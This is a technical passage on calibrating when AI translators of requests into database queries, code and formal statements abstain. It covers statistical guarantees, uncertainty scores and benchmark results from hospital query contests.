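With 1,000 labelled requests in the same proportions as the hundred, the 95% threshold has 30 errors in 600. A system with a true error rate of 10% would make so few errors in less than one in 1,000 samples, so the threshold passes. The 75% threshold has 80 errors in 800, which is exactly 10%. A system with a true error rate slightly above 10% could easily produce that result, so the testing stops. The intermediary returns the translations with 95% confidence, which cover 60% of requests. With only 100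 labelled requests, it would return no translations.

The method can work very well when labels are plentiful. Geifman and El-Yaniv used an earlier version on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their network classified about 93.5% of the photographs correctly when it answered every time. With about 5,000 labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% probability, while the network still answered on more than 78% of new photographs. But few deployers have 5,000 database queries that an expert has checked.

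The guarantee can mislead when labels are scarce. Suppose 100 hospitals follow the procedure with δ at 10%, and only ten find a threshold that passes. All ten thresholds could exceed the budget without violating the guarantee, because the 90 hospitals that return nothing count as successes. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) found this effect in simulations. In one, only 0.4% of calibration sets produced a threshold, and 69% of those thresholds exceeded the budget, though usually by a small margin. A deployer should therefore calculate beforehand how likely the procedure is to find any threshold with the available labels.

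### A promise about the average

*Conformal risk control* is a simpler method with a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that, for joint risk, selects the lowest threshold at which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Here n is the number of labelled requests, and k is the number for which the intermediary returns a wrong translation. Adding 1 to k allows for the possibility that it will do the same on the next request. For the hundred requests, the left side is 9/101, or 8.9%, at the 75% threshold, and 21/101, or 20.8%, if the intermediary returns everything. With a budget of 10%, the intermediary can therefore use the 75% threshold and cover 80% of requests. The same hundred labels were too few for Learn then Test to certify a selective risk of 10%.

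The proof depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the requests is equally likely. If we add the new request to the 100 labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 101. The rule keeps returned errors to at most 10% of the 101, even if the new request is one of those errors, so the chance that the new request ends in a returned error is at most 10%. Learn then Test makes the slightly stronger assumption that requests are independent draws from the same source.

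A limit on joint risk can still allow a high selective risk when coverage is low, because joint risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. An intermediary that answers 10% of requests and gets half of those answers wrong has a joint risk of only 5%, but a physician who receives one of its rules faces a 50% chance that the rule is wrong.

The simple rule requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious, so it doesn't work for selective risk, which can rise. If the intermediary returns ten translations, one of them wrong, and a stricter threshold withholds five of the correct ones, selective risk rises from 10% to 20%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to selective risk by adding a correction, which is larger when removing one labelled case would move the threshold a long way.

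The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets one might have drawn. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that any single calibration set may produce a threshold that breaks the budget. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on outlining polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have exceeded 10%. Some of that spread is noise from the test images.

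A guarantee that holds on average may be enough for a company that installs intermediaries at hundreds of hospitals and calibrates each one separately. A single hospital has one calibration set and one threshold, so it has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee of Learn then Test.

### How much a poor translator must withhold

Some error budgets require a lot of abstention, whatever the method. Suppose a translator gets 48 of 100 requests wrong, and the budget is a selective risk of 10%. Even with a score that ranks every right translation above every wrong one, the translator can return only the 52 right translations and about 5.8 wrong ones, since 5.8 is 10% of 57.8. It must withhold the other 42.2 or so.

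Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the general formula. Let μ be the error rate without abstention and p the coverage. Returned errors make up at most αp of all requests. Withheld errors make up at most 1 − p, which is the case where every withheld translation is wrong. Together they must account for all the errors, so

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

Rearranging gives the minimum share of requests to withhold:

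1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

With μ at 0.48 and α at 0.10, this is 0.38/0.90, or 42.2%. A 10% limit on joint risk would allow slightly less abstention, 38%, because the translator could return ten of the 48 errors it makes per 100 requests.

The minimum abstention rate falls quickly as translators improve. A translator that is wrong 5% of the time can meet a 10% error budget without abstaining. It can meet a 1% budget by abstaining on about 4% of requests if its score perfectly separates correct translations from wrong ones. Real scores are far from perfect, so the actual rate will be higher.

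Kotte tested how often a guarantee was possible in practice, using six open models much weaker than today's best. The models extracted names from text, filled in JSON records, answered questions and took multiple-choice tests. Kotte calls the method conformal risk control, but it tests thresholds in a fixed order and limits selective risk with 90% probability, as Learn then Test does. The table shows four of the eight datasets. Risk is the average loss per output, so a partly correct list of names counts as a partial error.

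| Dataset | Average confidence | Actual risk | Minimum abstention for a 10% budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JSON records | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Names in social media posts | 85.0% | 48.0% | 42.2% |
| Trivia questions | 80.9% | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Questions typed into Google | 80.6% | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Confidence was almost the same on the last two datasets, but the risk on one was nearly twice the risk on the other. A deployer who set a threshold from confidence alone would have had no warning of the higher risk.

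Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error budget, with budgets from 5% to 20%. The best of three statistical tests found a valid threshold for 80 of them, or 11%. Success was common only on the JSON records, where the models were nearly always right. Those records came from regular templates, which may have made them unusually easy. The certified thresholds were reliable, and over five random splits, only one of 409 had an error rate above its budget on the test data.

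### When the requests change

A threshold that is valid for one hospital's requests may fail at another. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset to keep the error rate within 10%, then used them on a different one, such as social media posts instead of newspaper text. The error rate exceeded 10% in 14 of 16 such transfers, and in the other two the model returned almost nothing. A method that adjusts the threshold after each result also failed in 14 of 16.

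These were severe tests, since the risk on every new dataset was at least 40% before abstention. Balaji set thresholds on school mathematics problems and applied them to other reasoning tasks, and the results better show which changes are dangerous. The error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The error rate among accepted answers was typically 94% of the rate without abstention, so the threshold had become nearly useless.

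The requests an intermediary receives might become harder when a new department starts using it or the database gains tables. Replacing the model also invalidates the old labels, even if the requests stay the same, and so does changing how the intermediary uses its score. Many systems generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest score, which favours wrong candidates that happen to score well. When Balaji did this with 32 candidates and a threshold calibrated on single answers, the error rate among accepted answers rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the target in three of the four cases with enough data to judge.

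The labelled cases must also be independent. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, studied five models that answered the same questions about medical images. Treating the five answers to each question as independent made it seem possible to accept 26.9% of answers while keeping the error rate below 20%. The valid figure was 6.0%, and the threshold that accepted 26.9% led to an error rate above 20% on new questions. Similarly, 1,000 queries from ten analysts who each ask much the same thing every week provide far less evidence than 1,000 unrelated queries.

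Continuous checking can restore a guarantee. In the 16 transfers, Kotte also tested a monitor that stops returning answers whenever it can't certify the current error rate, and it never exceeded the error budget. But the monitor needs feedback on whether each answer was right, including those it withheld. Kotte proves that no method that returns any answers can give such a guarantee under arbitrary change if it gets feedback only on the answers it returns. An intermediary may not get even that feedback, because users don't notice silent errors.

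### One error in ten thousand

Certifying a very small error budget α requires a very large calibration set. Even if none of the n calibration examples contains an error, conformal risk control requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1). If α is smaller, the method can't certify it and falls back on its most cautious setting, which for an intermediary means returning nothing. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes nearly the same condition in its theorem.

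Learn then Test needs more labels. If a system has a true error rate of α, the chance that m returned translations are all correct is (1 − α)ᵐ, and that chance must be at most δ. The table uses a δ of 10% and a single threshold chosen in advance.

| Error budget | Labelled requests for an average guarantee on joint risk | Returned translations, all right, for a 90% guarantee on selective risk |
|---:|---:|---:|
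| 10% | 9 | 22 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 23,025 |

These are minimums. A single error among the returned translations raises them, and testing several thresholds can too. For a 10% budget, Balaji's standard procedure divides δ among 20 thresholds, so it needs 51 error-free translations instead of 22.

If an expert takes ten minutes to check a translation, checking 9,999 translations takes about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year. The requests would also have to stay the same throughout. For errors that could kill someone, even a rate of one in 10,000 may be too high.

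A smaller calibration set provides little information about such errors. If one rule in 5,000 misses emergencies, a sample of 1,000 will contain no such rule about 82% of the time. The hospital could have a valid guarantee of a 1% error rate and little evidence about the error it fears most. It needs other protection, such as a person who checks every alert rule before it goes live.

Current results are far from meeting such budgets. Khanmohammadi and colleagues couldn't certify a 5% error rate on any of their three datasets, which ranged from about 1,000 to nearly 11,000 labelled questions. They found that labels can be more useful for improving the score than for setting the threshold. With 1,000 labelled questions and a 20% error limit, using half of them to retrain one score raised coverage from 6.8% to 37.6%. Their models answered only 31% to 72% of questions correctly, so a better model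 would allow a lower certified error rate and higher coverage.

### Trivial and lethal errors

A plain budget counts every error alike. Eight missed emergencies in 100 requests fit a joint-risk budget of 8% just as well as eight false alarms do. Conformal risk control can allow for the difference, because it works for any loss that has a maximum and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Instead of counting errors, the deployer adds up their costs and requires

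(total cost of returned errors + B)/(n + 1) ≤ β,

where B is the largest possible cost of one error and β is the acceptable average cost per request. *CHOIR* (2026) does this for predictions of how badly people are injured in road crashes, with a higher cost for overlooking a more severe injury.

As in the previous section, count the harm from a rule that raises false alarms as 20 and from one that misses emergencies as 1,000. Suppose that across 1,000 labelled requests, the system returns 29 rules that raise false alarms and one that misses emergencies. The left side is then (580 + 1,000 + 1,000)/1,001, or about 2.6, so the hospital can promise an average harm below 5 per request, the harm assigned to asking a question. With only 100 labelled requests, the left side would be at least 1,000/101, or 9.9, even without any errors. Weighting the errors doesn't remove the difficulty with rare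 catastrophes. If the harm from the worst error were 100,000, a promise of 5 would take at least 19,999 labelled requests.

It also requires a numerical severity for each kind of error, including a maximum for the worst case, although the error budget was supposed to make these numbers unnecessary. The expert who labels the calibration set must record the kind of each error. The loss must exclude the penalty for abstaining, because that penalty rises as the system becomes more cautious.

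A deployer who does know the costs should usually set a budget for selective risk that is stricter than the limit in Chow's rule. Kotte suggests setting the budget at the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. At a cost ratio of 10, this gives 10%, which is exactly the selective risk of the 75% threshold in the hundred-request example. But that threshold costs 100 in total, while the 95% threshold costs only 70 (see the table of four policies in the previous section). The budget limits an average, so the very reliable translations offset 20 others that are wrong a quarter of the time. Chow's rule applies to each translation separately and would withhold those 20.

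Learn then Test can enforce separate limits on several kinds of error at once. A hospital could allow false-alarm errors in 10% of returned rules and missed emergencies in 0.1%, and accept only a threshold that passes both tests. The committee then doesn't have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency. But with δ at 10%, it needs at least 2,302 returned rules in the calibration set, even if none of them misses an emergency.

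## Measurements: can a model tell when its translation is wrong?

Chow's rule needs the chance that a translation is wrong, and the statistical methods need a score that separates right translations from wrong ones reasonably well. Researchers have computed such scores from a model's internal probabilities, its stated confidence, how much its answers vary, and the English that a model produces when it translates the output back.

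### Token probabilities

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole translation. Long translations get tiny probabilities, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. They also use *entropy*, which is low when one next token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

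An example in Sharma and David (2025), *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, shows that a program's log-probability can be a poor guide to whether it is correct. The task was to count the passengers over 60 in a list of strings, each with a passenger's age at a fixed position. GPT-3.5 wrote three correct programs, with log-probabilities between −582 and −624. Another model wrote three programs that read the age from the wrong position, with log-probabilities of −443, −850 and −918, so the most probable of the six programs was wrong. Comparing probabilities across two models is a little unfair. A deeper problem is that the probability of one correct idea is spread over many ways of writing it. The three correct programs, for example, differ only in their variable names and the form of the loop.

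Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, tested token entropy on formal logic. Five models translated reasoning questions into a language for *solvers*, which are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. On one dataset, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 94.5% when it answered directly to 50% when a solver worked from its translation. Token probabilities were available for only one of the models, DeepSeek-v3. The AUROC of its token entropy on four datasets ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.70.

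Results for ordinary code are similar. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave seven models problems from programming contests. A good measure of uncertainty should be higher when code passes fewer tests, so its correlation with the share of tests passed should be strongly negative. The correlation for token entropy was about −0.4 for the two largest models, close to zero for three others, and positive for the remaining two (0.20 and 0.27).

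### Stated confidence

Anyone can ask a model how sure it is, even when the provider hides the token probabilities. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write 36,000 programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks. They then asked, in two separate requests, for the probability that each program worked and the probability that it was secure if it worked. They tested whether each program worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded. The models were often overconfident, and their estimates were further off for whether a program worked than for whether it was secure. The security estimates are hard to interpret, though, because the researchers counted every broken program as insecure but had told the models to assume that the program worked.

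ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and mostly stated either about 25% or more than 80%. The Brier score also rewards being right, so part of the gap between models reflects their knowledge.

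These figures date from June and July 2026. There don't seem to be comparable figures yet for code or specifications written by the strongest models of late 2026, and the older figures are a poor guide to how those models would do. Larger models usually did better on ConfidenceBench, but newer models did not always do better. Later experiments test whether a model acts on the confidence it states, which is a separate question.

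### Comparing what the programs do

One can also request the same translation several times and see how often the results agree. Comparing the text is too strict, since two queries can look different and mean the same thing. But code can run, so researchers run the candidates on the same inputs and group those with identical outputs. If pᵢ is the share of candidates in group i, the *semantic entropy* is

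−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Semantic entropy is zero if all the candidates behave alike. If ten candidates split seven to three, it is 0.88 bits. It predicts correctness much better than token-based measures do. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, its correlation with correctness was between −0.60 and −0.74 for all seven models.

Semantic entropy doesn't measure how much the groups differ. Suppose a model writes ten versions of the potassium alert. Seven fire on two high results in a row, and three fire on two high results within a day. The entropy is 0.88 whether the two kinds of rule give different results for one patient in ten or for every patient. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) therefore multiplies each other group's share by the fraction of inputs on which its output differs from that of the program the user would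 get. If the user gets one of the seven, the score is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 when the rules differ on one patient in ten, and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 when they differ on every patient.

This score had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84 on contest problems, using ten programs and ten inputs per problem. The AUROC was 0.825 for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model tested. An earlier method that also runs the programs but treats all differences alike scored between 0.53 and 0.69. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks are closer to everyday programming and often have many acceptable outputs, the new score's AUROC was only 0.668, though this was measured with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model.

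The choice of test inputs matters a good deal. If the only test patient has two high results an hour apart, both kinds of potassium rule fire and are put in the same group. He and colleagues normally started from the benchmark's own test cases, which a deployer wouldn't have. Without them, the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini on contest problems fell from 0.844 to 0.787. A small distance between rules can also mean a serious error, because the one patient in ten on whom they disagree may be the emergency. A hospital could address this by giving such patients more weight in the score.

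### Ambiguity or instability

Candidate translations may differ because the request is ambiguous or because the model is unreliable. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi separate these causes in two stages. A model first writes several interpretations of the request. It then writes three queries for each interpretation, runs them on a database of patient records, and puts the results into words. Another model rates how similar the interpretations are and how similar the answers are.

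The *ambiguity score* is high when the interpretations differ in meaning. The *instability score* measures how much the answers vary for reasons that the interpretations can't explain. To calculate it, the method arranges the similarities in tables: W_RR for pairs of answers, W_II for pairs of interpretations, and W_IR for which interpretation produced which answer (W_RI is the same table turned on its side). It then computes

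S = W_RR − W_RI W_II⁻¹ W_IR,

which removes the pattern that the interpretations account for, and takes the entropy of what remains. In the eczema example, suppose that "over 18 at diagnosis" gives one patient count three times and "over 18 now" gives another count three times. Ambiguity is then high and instability is low. If three queries for the same interpretation give three different counts, instability is high.

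The researchers tested this on 109 questions of the kind epidemiologists ask, with five models and four settings for each. When they supplied the interpretations, the instability score predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.762, compared with 0.600 for a single score based on all the answers. In a more realistic test, where the system had to find the interpretations itself, the instability score had an AUROC of 0.648 and the single score 0.687, a difference that could be due to chance. So the method's main practical advantage is suggesting whether a doubtful query needs a question or a review. The table shows the results of the realistic test, split at the median of each score.

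| Ambiguity | Instability | Queries | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | Low | 542 | 8 | 1.5% |
| High | Low | 548 | 18 | 3.3% |
| Low | High | 550 | 21 | 3.8% |
| High | High | 540 | 48 | 8.9% |

The last group contains about a quarter of the queries and 51% of the errors. Reviewing it would catch about twice as many errors as reviewing a random quarter, but would miss the other half. If an error is 20 times as bad as an abstention, Chow's rule allows a 5% chance of error, so the system could return the first three groups. If an error is 50 times as bad, the limit is 2%, and the system could return only the first group.

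Even that is uncertain. Eight errors in 542 queries are compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, and the same 109 questions recur across models and settings, so the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest. The study also didn't test whether asking the epidemiologist would have fixed the ambiguous queries.

### When a model makes the same mistake every time

Agreement among candidates shows that a model's output is predictable, but the output can still be wrong. If a physician means two high results within a day and the model always takes "consecutive" to mean in a row, the candidates will all agree on the wrong rule, however many are sampled. Small samples can also miss disagreement. A model that writes a different version 5% of the time will still produce ten matching candidates about 60% of the time.

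Wei and colleagues measured how often two small open models repeated the same mistake across samples on easy contest problems. They sampled six programs per problem and looked at the problems where at least three were wrong. At least five of the six programs shared one wrong behaviour in 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. Semantic entropy is low in such cases, so an intermediary that relied on it would return a wrong program.

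Better models may have more of this problem, because their occasional mistakes are less random. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi found that when Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model they tested, made errors, it seemed to give wrong answers consistently. Giving a model retrieved reference material can have the same effect. When they did this with GPT-OSS, the median instability of its wrong answers fell from 0.296 to 0.025, slightly below the 0.030 for its right answers, so higher instability no longer signalled an error.

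One remedy is to compare different models, which may make different mistakes. When Wei and colleagues took three programs from each of their two small models, the share of those mostly-wrong problems with one dominant wrong behaviour fell to 6%. With a threshold set to let through only 5% of wrong programs, Qwen3-8B alone let through 40% of the right ones, and adding GLM4-9B raised this to 72%. Mixing models also changes which program the user gets, so the better score may not explain all of the gain. Pairing gpt-oss-120B with a smaller model from the same family did not improve the score's correlation with correctness.

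Different models can also default to the same reading of a request. On the film request from the first section, all four models averaged the daily prices. A fifth model that did the same would have raised confidence in that reading without any evidence that the analyst wanted it.

### Translating back into English

In *back-translation*, a model describes the finished formula or program in English without seeing the original request, and a person or another model compares this description with the request. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, break both texts into clauses and check whether each clause in one has a counterpart in the other. They combine this check with automatic tests, and they used the combined method on 541 statements about what Java programs should do. For example, an element inserted into a list at a valid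 position should then be found at that position.

One translation of that statement crashes when the inserted element is empty. The automatic tests caught this flaw, but the translation's English description still got a perfect score, because the word "equals" doesn't specify how the code handles an empty value. With a fairly small model, the full system raised the share of returned translations that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset and from 64% to 85% on another. When two candidates remained, a simulated user who knew the right answer chose between them, so real users might see a smaller gain. A later section describes a trial that combines back-translation with agreement among samples.

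A *round-trip check* uses a solver to compare logical formulas instead of comparing English texts. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 turn 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic. Each model then translated its formulas into English, and translated that English back into logic without access to the original rule. A solver searched for any situation in which the two formulas gave different results, and a rule passed if there was none. At first, 45–67% of rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. A procedure that located and repaired the faulty step raised this to 79–86%.

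Passing the check is some evidence that the formula is faithful. The researchers used a small language model to judge whether each rule's back-translation had drifted from the original meaning. Rules that failed the check after repair had drifted 1.45 to 2.52 times as often as rules that passed, but about 16% of passing rules had also drifted. These figures are rough because the small model has known weaknesses on legal text.

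A more basic limitation is that the check never compares either formula with the original rule. If the first translation omits a condition, the English version and the second formula will omit it too, so the two formulas will agree. If the last two steps were perfect, every rule would pass, however bad the first translation was. The check catches an error in the first step only when a later step changes the meaning again, perhaps because the faulty formula was odd or hard to describe. It is therefore weak against omissions, which were the most common error when Claude translated the British cancer guidelines.

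### Three statements about a maximum

Formal mathematics has unusually powerful automatic checks, and wrong translations still get past them. Mohammad and Sheikh give the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (A closed interval, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive, is compact.) They list three versions in Lean, in which K is the compact set and f the function:

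- If K is not empty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- Some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- If K is not empty, then for every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x).

All three type-check, but only the first is faithful. The second is false when K is empty, because there is no x to choose. The third is true but trivial, since x can be y itself, so it doesn't express the theorem. Searching for a proof would expose the error in the second version but not in the third. Back-translation might accept the second version, because the English sentence omits "not empty" and so is closer in wording to the false version than to the faithful one.

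Mohammad and Sheikh propose testing a formal statement by what follows from it. A language model lists statements that the English theorem should imply and others that it should not, and Lean's proof tools check whether the same is true of the formal version. One candidate formal statement was that every continuous function on an interval is uniformly continuous, which left out the requirement that the interval be closed. The method flagged it by trying the function 1/x between 0 and 1, which is continuous but not uniformly continuous.

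The next table shows the share of altered statements that each check caught while wrongly flagging 2–3% of faithful ones. The last column applies these rates to a translator that gets 19.4% of statements wrong, the error rate the paper reports for an existing system.

| Check | Altered statements caught | Selective risk afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Type-checking | 11.4% | 17.9% |
| Searching for a proof | 41.2% | 12.7% |
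| Back-translation | 58.9% | 9.3% |
| A language model as judge | 63.3% | 8.3% |
| Testing what follows | 89.6% | 2.5% |

The paper's detailed results show that the 41.2% comes from the search for a proof. The abstract wrongly attributes it to type-checking, which is much weaker, and the first section repeated this error. The paper's categories also add up to 2,132 pairs instead of the stated 2,183, so its exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Most of the errors were artificial, made by fixed rules such as dropping a condition. On 384 statements written by a model, the new method agreed with experts almost as well as two experts agreed with each other, and the language-model judge did clearly worse.

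### From a score to a decision

A score can rank translations well and still be useless in a cost calculation. Ganguly and colleagues had models write five solver programs per question, counted how often each program used each rule of the language's grammar, and computed the entropy of those choices. A model that keeps changing the structure of its programs gets a high score. With o3-mini on a set of logic puzzles, the AUROC was 0.93. (With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on the same puzzles it was 0.54, and the 0.93 seems to rest on a single wrong program among about 94, judging from the pattern of the published values.)

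The same score had a *calibration error* of 0.44, which is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers. Since nearly all of o3-mini's programs were right, the confidence derived from the score must have averaged roughly 55%. A deployer with a cost ratio of 20 needs 95% confidence, and so would have withheld a large share of right translations. A deployer can fix this by recording how often translations with a given score are right and using that frequency as the probability. This requires labelled translations with scores near the threshold.

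An intermediary can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated where errors matter most. Suppose it states 95% confidence in each of 1,000 alert rules, and 950 are right. Of the 900 rules for routine matters, 873 are right, so 3% are wrong. Of the 100 rules for emergencies, only 77 are right, so 23% are wrong. The stated confidence matches the overall accuracy but greatly understates the chance of error in an emergency rule. If an error in an emergency rule is ten times as bad as asking a question, the intermediary should ask whenever the chance of error is above 10%. It will instead return these rules without asking, because it puts that chance at 5%.

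There is some evidence that models' confidence gets less reliable on harder work. Siddiq and colleagues found that models were less well calibrated on code that had to fit into a larger project than on self-contained programs. A hospital should therefore check calibration separately on the requests where errors would do the most harm, although if those requests are rare, it will have the fewest labelled examples of them.

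## Trials on database queries

Researchers have scored abstention on database queries with an explicit penalty for mistakes, so these trials test fairly directly the calculations that weigh mistakes against abstaining. Few of the trials let the system ask the user anything, so most test whether it declines or withholds a query.

### The reliability score

*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *reliability score*. Its test mixes questions that the database can answer with questions that it can't. One unanswerable question was about the average attendance capacity of a set of shows, but the database records only attendance. A system built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o made a silent error by averaging the attendance figures and returning 1326.4.

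| | Right query | Wrong query | Abstains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answerable question | +1 | −c | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | not possible | −c | +1 |

The reliability score is the average number of points per question, written as a percentage. Lee and colleagues set the penalty c to 0, 10, and the number of questions in the test. At the last setting, a single mistake outweighs the points from all the other questions.

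The choice of c can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 20 of them unanswerable.

| System | Right queries | Correct refusals | Needless abstentions | Wrong queries | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bold | 74 | 16 | 0 | 10 | **90%** | −10% | −910% |
| Cautious | 50 | 20 | 29 | 1 | 70% | **60%** | −30% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20% | 20% | **20%** |

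The bold system beats the cautious one until c reaches about 2.2. Once c passes 50, refusing everything beats both.

The score at any c equals the score at zero minus c times the joint risk, so two published scores are enough to work out how many wrong queries a system returned. TrustSQL's scores show the same kind of reversal. On 952 questions about flights, half of them unanswerable, one system used GPT-4o to filter out unanswerable questions and GPT-3.5 to write the queries. It scored 88.9% at c = 0 and −2.5% at c = 10. Adding a GPT-4o check on the finished queries lowered the first score to 54.5% and raised the second to 51.4%.

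The check cut wrong queries from 87 to 3, but it also cut correct ones from 376 to 43. Refusing every question would have scored 50%, so nearly all of the 51.4% score came from refusals. Across four datasets and 14 methods, only one result was above zero at the harshest penalty. The method that achieved it returned one query, which was correct, and abstained on the other 1,053 questions.

### The 2024 contest on hospital records

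*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) reports a contest that used this score. The questions were based on a poll of more than 200 staff at a South Korean university hospital. The test had 1,167 questions, 233 of them unanswerable, and the main ranking used c = 10. The table shows the top four of eight teams, with counts of wrong queries calculated from the scores.

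| Team | How it abstained | Wrong queries | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = 1,167 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LG AI Research and KAIST | Trained ChatGPT on questions that a model had labelled unanswerable | 8 | 88.2% | 81.3% | −712% |
| PromptMind | Returned a query only if three models agreed | 9 | 82.6% | 74.9% | −817% |
| ProbGate | Set a cutoff on token probabilities | 9 | 81.9% | 74.2% | −818% |
| KU-DMIS | Returned a query only if repeated samples agreed | 15 | 72.1% | 59.2% | −1,428% |
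| Refusing everything | | 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

No team scored above zero at the harshest penalty, and the organisers concluded that the systems were far from completely reliable. But that penalty is extreme, because it makes a query worth returning only at more than 99.9% confidence. The winning system had a joint risk of 0.7% and scores higher than refusing every question for any penalty c below about 99. At a cost ratio of 50 (c = 49), it would still score about 55%.

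Errors would probably be more common in a real hospital. Of the 134 question patterns in the test, 100 also appeared in the training data. The database held only 100 patients, and the organisers had removed duplicate values to reduce ambiguity. They also warn that training on a model's own labels for the test questions, which worked well in the contest, may not carry over to live use.

*M3* (2025) tested a smaller model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20B, on 100 of the contest's unanswerable questions, and the model abstained on only 69. The main failure that the paper describes as correctable was running a valid query on related data and labelling the result as if it answered the question.

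### A checker for finished queries

A hospital may buy a system that writes database queries, be unable to modify it, and add a separate checker after it. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) tests such checkers. A checker receives the question and a finished query, and can keep the query, correct it, or label the question ambiguous or unanswerable. The 4,200 cases are divided equally among correct queries, incorrect queries, ambiguous questions and unanswerable questions. The table shows three of the seven checkers, all built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

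| Checker | Right queries kept | Wrong queries fixed | Ambiguous questions caught | Unanswerable questions caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Judges question and query together | 97.9% | 49.6% | 31.6% | 70.7% |
| Classifies the question first | 80.4% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 93.0% |
| Combines both and rechecks its output | 95.9% | 53.8% | 39.0% | 86.8% |

All three missed most of the ambiguous questions. For the question "Sodium?", models accepted a query that looks up the word "Sodium" in a list of laboratory tests and returns the same word. When a query runs, models seem less likely to detect that the question doesn't make sense.

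Which checker is better depends on how much worse a wrong query is than an abstention. Suppose a query writer gets 80 of 100 answerable questions right, and the checkers perform as they did in SCARE. Without a checker, users receive 20 wrong queries. The combined checker reduces that to about 9.6 and abstains on 3 questions, while the checker that classifies first reduces it to about 7.8 but abstains on 19. The second checker is better only if a wrong query is more than about nine times as bad as an abstention.

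### Results from 2026

Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, applied Chow's rule to agents, which run several queries and revise them before answering. They trained small text classifiers on transcripts of past attempts, so the confidence comes from a separate monitor and not from the agent. They then tested five agents on 2,101 hospital questions, 3% of them unanswerable. The results for GPT-4o were:

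| System | c = 1 | c = 4 | c = 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o alone | 8% | −108% | −302% |
| GPT-4o with the monitor | 24% | 2% | 3% |
| Refusing everything | 3% | 3% | 3% |

At c = 1, the monitor reduced coverage from 84% to 55% and raised the share of returned answers that were right from 54% to 69%. At c = 9, the rule requires 90% confidence, which the monitor's estimate exceeded on only three questions. Abstaining on nearly everything was sensible for an agent this unreliable, but it made the agent nearly useless. All five agents used models far weaker than today's best, so a current model might well earn a positive score at c = 9.

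But the monitor may work less well on better agents. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.92 on the two least accurate agents, whose transcripts were full of error messages, and 0.76 on GPT-4o, whose failures looked more like its successes.

Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, combined several signals into one score, including the judgements of models from two providers. With a target of at most 30% wrong among the returned queries, the system using this score answered 27% of questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong. No threshold on agreement among repeated samples met that target. A formal statistical guarantee was possible only at a limit of 40%, with the system answering 16% of questions.

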